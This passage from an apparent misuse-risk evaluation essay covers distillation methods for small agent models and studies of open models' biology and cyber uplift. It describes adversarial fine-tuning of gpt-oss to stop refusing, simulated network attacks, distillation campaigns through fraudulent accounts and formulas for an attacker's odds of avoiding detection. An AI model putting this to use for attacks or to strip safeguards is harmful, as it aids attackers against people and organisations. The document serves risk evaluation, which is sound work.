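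*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but still large difference on the same benchmark. The teacher was a 7B model already trained with reinforcement learning to do household tasks well. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 7.9% to 32.1% after training on recorded runs and to 65.7% after on-policy distillation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 9.3%, 54.3% and 75.4%. Practising in situations it reaches itself seems to matter more for the smaller student, which makes more mistakes and so spends more time in situations the teacher would have avoided.

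### Why the teacher's grades become unreliable

In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades whatever the student produces, including turns that follow a long series of mistakes. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, measured how unlikely the student's text was under the teacher model and found that it became more unlikely with each turn. This improved only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. They conclude that the student's errors lead it into situations that are unfamiliar to the teacher too, so the teacher's corrections are least reliable after those errors, when the student most needs them.

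High surprise doesn't prove that the teacher is uncertain, since a good teacher should also assign low probability to a bad action. Wang and colleagues also saw disagreement between teacher and student increase over the turns, and they acknowledge that either teacher uncertainty or bad student actions could explain it.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *TurnOPD*, where the measured disagreement mostly shrank in later turns. On ALFWorld, it was often lower in failed runs than in successful ones. They attribute this to failed runs falling into loops, because once a text is repetitive enough, the teacher also predicts more repetition. In the example above, if the teacher's probability of repeating the failed call rises from 5% to 80%, $D$ falls from 2.4 to about 0.04, so the student gets almost no correction even though it is still stuck.

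They express this as a bound. Let $\lambda$ be the share of probability that the context forces on both models, and $\Delta$ their disagreement about the rest. The measured disagreement $K$ then satisfies

$$K\le(1-\lambda)\Delta$$

If the context determines 90% of the next token's probability, at most a tenth of the real disagreement between teacher and student is visible. The self-conditioning that affects the student therefore affects the teacher too.

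The reason for the studies' opposite trends is unclear. They used different models and measures, and a student that reaches new situations may behave differently from one that repeats the same steps. In either case, a longer run doesn't necessarily provide more useful training.

### Four ways to improve the training

In Guided-OPD, the method that Li and colleagues propose, the teacher acts at each turn with probability $\beta$ and the student with probability $1-\beta$. $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over the first 80% of training, so the student acts alone for the last 20%. The teacher's turns keep early runs in situations the teacher can grade.

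They trained three Qwen3 students with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher, on ALFWorld, the simulated shop WebShop and the science experiments of ScienceWorld. These are the average success rates:

| Student | Untrained | Plain on-policy distillation | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% |

Li and colleagues stress that the smallest student had the largest relative gain over plain on-policy distillation, at 33%, compared with 20% for the largest student. All three students gained about four points. The largest student came close to matching the teacher, but the teacher completed only 27.7% of the tasks, so the student was still a poor agent.

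One of their experiments shows why the teacher's help has to be withdrawn. When they held $\beta$ constant, using 0.75 instead of 0.25 raised the 1.7B student's partial score from 34.4 to 35.9 but lowered its success rate from 16.1% to 14.8%. With more help, the student apparently learned to take more of the right steps without learning to complete the task.

TCOD, the method of Wang and colleagues, controls the length of the runs instead. In one version, the student starts by practising only the first turn or two, and the limit then rises step by step. In the other, the teacher carries out most of a successful run and the student finishes it, and the handover gradually moves earlier. On ALFWorld, plain on-policy distillation scored 65.7% with Qwen2.5-3B and 75.4% with Qwen2.5-7B. The better version of TCOD raised these scores to 81.4% and 86.4%.

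TCOD's largest reported gain is less informative. With a general 30B teacher, plain on-policy distillation left Qwen3-1.7B with an average success rate of 0.17% over three benchmarks, and TCOD raised this to 18.2–18.8%. For Qwen3-4B, where plain distillation worked, the average gain was less than two points. Li and colleagues also trained a 1.7B student, with nearly the same teacher, and their plain distillation didn't collapse, so the collapse was probably due to details of the training setup rather than the student's size.

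The other two methods change how much weight each turn receives. In SAGE-OPD, the teacher decides whether a turn needs correcting, and training gives less weight to the teacher's low-confidence corrections. This raised the 0.6B student's success rate from 55.0% to 57.9% on familiar ALFWorld layouts, about four more tasks out of 140, and from 56.7% to 61.9% on new ones.

TurnOPD shortens runs whose later turns add little, and gradually shifts training weight to the late turns that remain. Without this shift, the deepest third of the turns accounted for less than 5% of the training signal on ALFWorld. TurnOPD raised a 1.7B student's score from 83.0% to 86.3% and cut training time from 4.4 hours to 1.9.

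All four studies trained a Qwen3-1.7B student on ALFWorld, yet their results differ enormously:

| Method | Teacher | Untrained student | Plain on-policy distillation | With the new method | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCOD | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | – | 0.3% | 25.0% | 39.6% |
| Guided-OPD | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.1% | 23.6% | 32.9% | 43.6% |
| SAGE-OPD | Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 60.0% | 64.3% | 61.4% |
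| TurnOPD | Qwen3-8B, trained on ALFWorld | 0.0% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 90.8% |

The training method mattered much less than the teacher's skill at the task. The student of an 8B specialist did far better than the students of 30B general models. Scores before training also ranged from 0% to 26% for what should be the same model, presumably because the prompts, harnesses and test splits differed. An evaluator who copies a training method from one of these studies should therefore first check how well the teacher does in the evaluator's own harness.

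### The level small open models have reached

Cui and colleagues report recent scores for small open models after reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. They trained each model for tool use on one collection of practice tasks and tested it on two others: BFCL and TAU2-Bench, in which the model serves simulated customers. For household tasks and shopping, they trained and tested in the same environments. These are the scores at full precision:

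| Model | BFCL | TAU2-Bench | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 32.6% | 68.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50.4% | 62.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 64.2% | 61.5% | 72.4% | 84.6% |

The newer Qwen3.5-4B has half the parameters of Qwen3-8B but does nearly twice as well on customer service and about equally well on shopping and household tasks. Since the practice tasks were the same, the difference must come from the original models, most likely from how Qwen trained them. These benchmarks differ from ACBench's, but models of this size can clearly do much better than the failure of DeepSeek's 7B student on ACBench suggested.

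Further training can also restore most of the performance these models lose when compressed. Storing Qwen3-8B's weights at 4 bits with a standard method lowered its average score on five benchmarks by about 7 points, and further training with Cui and colleagues' method recovered all but 0.4 points of that loss. After 32 GPU-hours of this training, the model already scored higher on TAU2-Bench than the other 4-bit versions. An evaluator who downloads a compressed copy and tests it without further training may attribute to the model losses that a user could reverse.

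Smaller models still do much worse than the leading models on harder tasks. On ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded almost twice as often as Qwen3.6-27B, even without any faults. Qwen3.6-27B is much larger than any open model in the table, and the comparison does not measure how much further training would help.

None of the training studies in this section tested software repair or work in a terminal. Li and colleagues leave open whether Guided-OPD works for agents that edit real codebases. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld runs last up to 30 turns, but the student chooses from a limited set of text commands, whereas a program can be wrong in many ways and an edit can break something unrelated. The scores above therefore can't replace results on a software benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator interested in software work needs to run the repaired student on such a benchmark, alongside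 the teacher and a leading open model in the same harness.

### What training repaired and what remains

To see how far a repair has gone, an evaluator can calculate the share of the student's gap to its teacher that training closed. The SAGE-OPD experiments allow this for plain on-policy distillation on three kinds of task, all with Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

| Task | 0.6B, before → after | 1.7B, before → after | Teacher |
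|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar layouts | 1.4% → 55.0% | 25.7% → 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Questions that need searching | 5.7% → 25.5% | 18.3% → 30.1% | 35.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 3.4% → 2.0% | 3.4% → 4.7% | 10.7% |

Training closed about 90% of the gap on household tasks for the smaller student and 96% for the larger, but only about two thirds of the gap on search questions for both. *TurnOPD* shows the same pattern with other models. Plain training closed about 90% of the gap on household tasks for a 1.7B student, but only half on search questions for a 2B one. It achieved almost nothing on ScienceWorld, but the teacher there was too weak for the student to learn much from it.

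Training most easily removed procedural failures, such as writing calls that the harness can't parse, ignoring the tools and not finishing a familiar kind of task. These failures came largely from the early recipe for distilled models, which used text-only traces with no tools and no practice on the student's own mistakes. The Fission-GRPO results on error recovery also support this explanation. If a 0.6B model can overcome a failure with training, small size can't explain that failure.

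Other weaknesses shrink with training but still depend on size. After identical training, the scores of Kang and colleagues' agents rose steadily with size, from 19.2% at 0.5B to 39.9% at 7B. The smaller agents wrote more invalid code, searched less often, and tended to rely on the first document they found even when it didn't contain the answer. To answer a search question, the student has to detect that information is missing and write a better query, which may be harder to learn than the routine of a household task. Silent faults probably belong in this group too, since even the 27B model in ToolMaze handled them badly, but none of these studies tried to train models to handle them better.

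A student model can learn to do tasks that its teacher rarely manages. Wang and colleagues collected 121 household tasks on which their teacher had failed in ten attempts. In a new test, the teacher solved 6.6% of them and the best 7B student solved 20.7%. The comparison favours the student, because the researchers chose the tasks for the teacher's failures.

On-policy distillation also needs an environment where the student can practise. ALFWorld can restart a simulated kitchen thousands of times at almost no cost and immediately check whether the mug is in the right cupboard. If a task lacks a simulator or a quick way to judge success, a student of any size can't practise it this way. A user would then have to rely on skills learned from other tasks, and the evaluator should test that transfer by training the student in one environment and testing it in another.

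## Judging what the failures mean for misuse

Whether a student's remaining failures limit a particular kind of misuse depends mostly on who keeps the long task on track. A person may ask the model for advice and do the work himself, supervise it while it acts as an agent, or leave it to work alone. A repetition loop can ruin a night of unattended work, but it delays someone who only wanted advice by about a minute.

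### Who keeps the task on track

When a person asks a model for advice, the person keeps track of the plan, carries out each step and sees the results. The model needs no tools, and its horizon length hardly matters because each exchange ends with an answer. An unattended agent has to do the person's part as well. The table gives judgements, not measurements, of how much each failure probably matters in each case.

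| Failure | Person asks for advice | Person supervises an agent | Agent works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | Person asks again | Person restarts the run | Uses up the run unless the harness detects it |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Some waiting | Some waiting | Higher cost per run |
| Unreadable tool calls | No effect | Person or harness corrects them | Can end the run unless the harness corrects them |
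| Plausible wrong answer | Serious if the person can't check it | Serious if the person can't check it | Serious unless a program can check it |
| Short horizon | Little effect | Person divides up the task | Usually decisive |

The horizon formula that allows for repairs shows how much a supervisor can extend an agent's horizon. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right and never repairs an error has a 50% horizon of 7 steps when it works alone. A supervisor who corrects 20% of its errors extends this to only 9 steps, but one who corrects 80% extends it to 35, and one who corrects 95% extends it to 139. Raising the agent's own accuracy to 95% would extend its unsupervised horizon to only 14 steps.

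Someone who can spot 95% of a weak agent's errors could probably do much of the work without it, so the agent would save them time but add little to what they can achieve. A complete novice misses most of the errors. The people who gain most may be those in between, such as a programmer who works outside their specialty but knows how to run a test.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists six attributes of a possible attacker that an evaluator should specify before testing: technical skill, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Domain knowledge largely determines whether the attacker notices a wrong answer, and money and time determine how many times they can retry after a failed run.

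### What novices achieved with advice

The best evidence about advice comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks, three of which formed the core of a longer biological workflow. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 participants could use ordinary websites, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models. They were told what to achieve but not how, and could retry as often as they liked.

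Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may still have helped, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. They could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

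They fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the same analysis gave a ratio of only 1.32, so the gain on a typical task shouldn't be multiplied across the three, which would make it nearly threefold.

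Participants with models did make more partial progress. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the group with models than of the other group. On the task where the models seemed to help most, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and those with models finished about six days earlier on average.

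The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong answers that novices couldn't tell were wrong. On one task, participants needed recommendations for specific materials, and the models frequently recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as those without. Those who used the models more didn't do better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual work better by watching someone do it.

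Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

If wrong advice held the novices back, a small student would probably help them even less. DeepSeek's 7B student answers only about half of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. This limit would come from missing knowledge, not from loops or a short horizon, and a newer student might know more. To judge the risk from advice, an evaluator should measure how often the answers are wrong and how often a novice notices, since neither can be estimated well from how often the model loops.

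### From computer tasks to physical work

Novices gain much more from models when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task, although this study measured the accuracy of answers and the laboratory study measured the completion of physical tasks.

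Benchmark scores had suggested a larger effect in the laboratory. In early 2025, before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the people who ran the trial notes in a post for METR (2026).

Retrying also helps less with physical work. A user can restart a looping model in seconds, but a failed laboratory step can waste days and materials. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and equipment and set no limit on attempts, but only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. Someone working outside the trial would have to obtain everything and pay for each failed attempt. The trial also tested the tasks separately, so even those nine didn't show that they could carry out a complete project.

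No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A larger effect in such a trial wouldn't imply an equally large increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement about an imagined result, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't treat an uplift ratio as a multiplier of risk.

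### OpenAI's worst-case test

In a worst-case test, a skilled team tries to make a model as dangerous as possible before its release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with access to a command line.

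OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, but Wallace and colleagues report results only for the larger one. That choice makes sense for a decision about release, because the larger model is more capable, but their results don't show how much less a determined user could do with the smaller one.

In biology, the model became very good at answering written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk threshold. On OpenAI's tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found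 that open models scored higher on text-based measures of harmful capability after fine-tuning.

The cybersecurity tests are more relevant to agentic failures. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 problems from security competitions, but its score on professional-level problems hardly changed. They also tested it in five simulated networks, where an agent has to explore and link many steps together. Every model they tested on these networks, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

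Most of the observed failures were general weaknesses of the agent, not gaps in its knowledge of security. The model wasted time on slow commands, struggled to format its tool calls, underused hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. DeepSeek's distilled models fail in similar ways on much easier tasks. So in August 2025, agentic failures did limit what a 120B open model could do by itself, and an expensive attempt to fix them didn't eliminate them.

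This is the best evidence for the argument from failure, but it doesn't transfer easily to the students. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues say this is why more training achieved so little. DeepSeek's students had almost no such training, so an adversary would have much more room to improve them. Wallace and colleagues also used a simple harness, and they acknowledge that one that tracked the agent's progress or divided up the work might have raised the scores.

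### Open models in simulated network attacks

An agent carrying out an attack unattended needs nearly all the abilities that small distilled models lack. Larger open models have become much better at such long tasks since the gpt-oss study.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind leading closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open model it covered, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier in a longer test.

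The longer test is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was released seven months earlier and wasn't among the leaders in cybersecurity.

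The gap is larger on the long test, as one would expect if open models are worse at sustaining a long task. AISI considers the long test weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. The long test also doesn't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by restarting the model at the point where it stalled, with a short, accurate summary of what it had done. If the model completes the next step, its own long record probably caused the stall. If it still fails, it probably lacks the skill, and a better harness wouldn't help much.

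Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 went further in the same network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable models in earlier tests completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, but it shows that an open model can complete an attack of this length. Moonshot has since released the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

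The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. It contains a deliberate path to the goal, has no active defenders and doesn't penalise an agent for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. On a separate test of 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so for about 20.

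### When a larger open model is available

These results lead to the strongest objection to the argument from failure. Someone who wants an unattended attack has no reason to rely on a 7B student if he can download a far better model for free. Let $P_i$ be his chance of success with model $i$, among all the models he can obtain and run. If he chooses well, his chance is

$$P_{\text{best}}=\max_i P_i$$

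An attacker's chance of success depends on the best model he can get, so having a weak model as another option doesn't lower it. If the distilled model never succeeds but a larger open model succeeds in one run out of ten, he can use the larger model and have a 10% chance per run. The distilled model's failures limit him only if he can't get a better model.

The objection applies to small models too. A person who can run nothing larger than 8 billion parameters can choose a newer model than a student from January 2025, such as Qwen3.5-4B, which performs well on several agentic benchmarks after training. The evaluator should therefore compare the student with the best model that runs on the same hardware, as well as with larger ones.

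By the same reasoning, releasing one more weak student adds little or nothing to what people can do if better models are already available. Wallace and colleagues made a similar comparison before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and found that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They didn't retrain the other models to bring out their worst-case abilities, so they may have underestimated what those models can do.

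Developers can't rely only on this comparison, though. Each new model may add little to those already available, but a series of such releases can add up to a large change. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They add that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

### What newer models may have learned from their teachers

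Some open models may owe part of their agentic skill to distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists what each company was after:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
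|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic says that all three campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, but its list of DeepSeek's targets includes no tool use or agentic work. The other two companies account for about 99% of the exchanges. If the figures are right, agentic skills were a main target by volume, and developers are now collecting the kind of examples that DeepSeek left out of its 2025 training set.

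The accusation comes from Anthropic, a competitor that also uses it to argue for export controls. Anthropic identified who ran the campaigns mainly from internal account and network data, which outsiders can't check. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the resulting models improved, because an exchange may be only one turn of a longer task and the companies could have trained their models in many other ways.

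Distillation may pass on agentic skill without passing on every dangerous skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 did poorly on software vulnerabilities because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so the training set would contain few answers to such requests. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a model that is weaker overall could show the same gap. Comparing Kimi K3 with the leading closed models on equally long tasks outside cybersecurity would help to decide between the two explanations.

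If the explanation is right, a distilled model could be good at long tasks but still be limited by what it knows. An evaluator who looked only for loops and poor recovery would miss that limit. They might also find no limit in a domain where the teacher's answers were freely available.

### Where a small student's failures still matter

Larger open models are impractical for some people. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone take up about 1,400 gigabytes, compared with 3.5 gigabytes for a 7B student. Someone who wants to do all the work on a desktop computer has to use a small model.

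Most people could rent access to a larger model instead, and the price is unlikely to stop them. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. However, the company renting out the model keeps payment records and may notice misuse. This protection is incomplete because no one can make every company that hosts an open model monitor its customers.

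A small student is cheap to run but may be expensive to use. If each run costs $c$ in computing, checking it costs $h$, and a run succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of one success is

$$C=\frac{c+h}{p}$$

If a person needs ten minutes to check each run and one run in 100 succeeds, they spend about 17 hours checking for every success. With a model that succeeds one time in ten, they spend less than two. A lower price per token doesn't reduce this time. The more reliable model loses this advantage when a program can check the results.

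Failed attempts are a greater problem for someone who has to stay unnoticed. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, each failed attempt leads to detection with probability $a$, and detection ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before detection is then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p$) and each failure has a 10% chance of being detected and ending the attack ($a$), the attacker's overall chance of success is about 9%, no matter how many attempts he is prepared to make. If $p$ rises to 10%, the overall chance rises to 53%. When failures are invisible, $a$ is zero and an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. This model is simplified, but it shows why a high failure rate limits attacks against live systems more than work the attacker can do on his own machines.

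Wallace and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about gpt-oss, estimating that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level competition problems. A well-resourced group might accept that many attempts when searching public software for flaws on its own computers, but they would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on another organisation's network. A distilled model that repeats the same failed action would presumably be even easier to notice.

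The argument that these failures limit misuse also lacks direct evidence. Hong and colleagues gave novices the leading models, Wallace and colleagues retrained a 120B model, and AISI tested some of the largest open models. None of them gave people a small distilled model to use on a long task.

A trial could fill this gap with harmless tasks that need the same abilities. One group would use only the web, a second would also have the student, and a third would have a larger open model instead of the student. Comparing the student's group with the web group would measure the student's uplift, and comparing it with the larger model's group would show how much the student's weaknesses hold its users back. The researchers should also record each time a participant restarts or corrects the model, to show which failures a person can work around.

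Such a trial needs moderately difficult tasks. If only 6.6% of the web group succeed, as in the laboratory trial, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 320 people per group. If 30% succeed, detecting a rise to 50% takes about 90 per group. Both figures come from a standard calculation with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test. Computer tasks of that difficulty would make the trial affordable, but they couldn't show how much the student helps with physical work.
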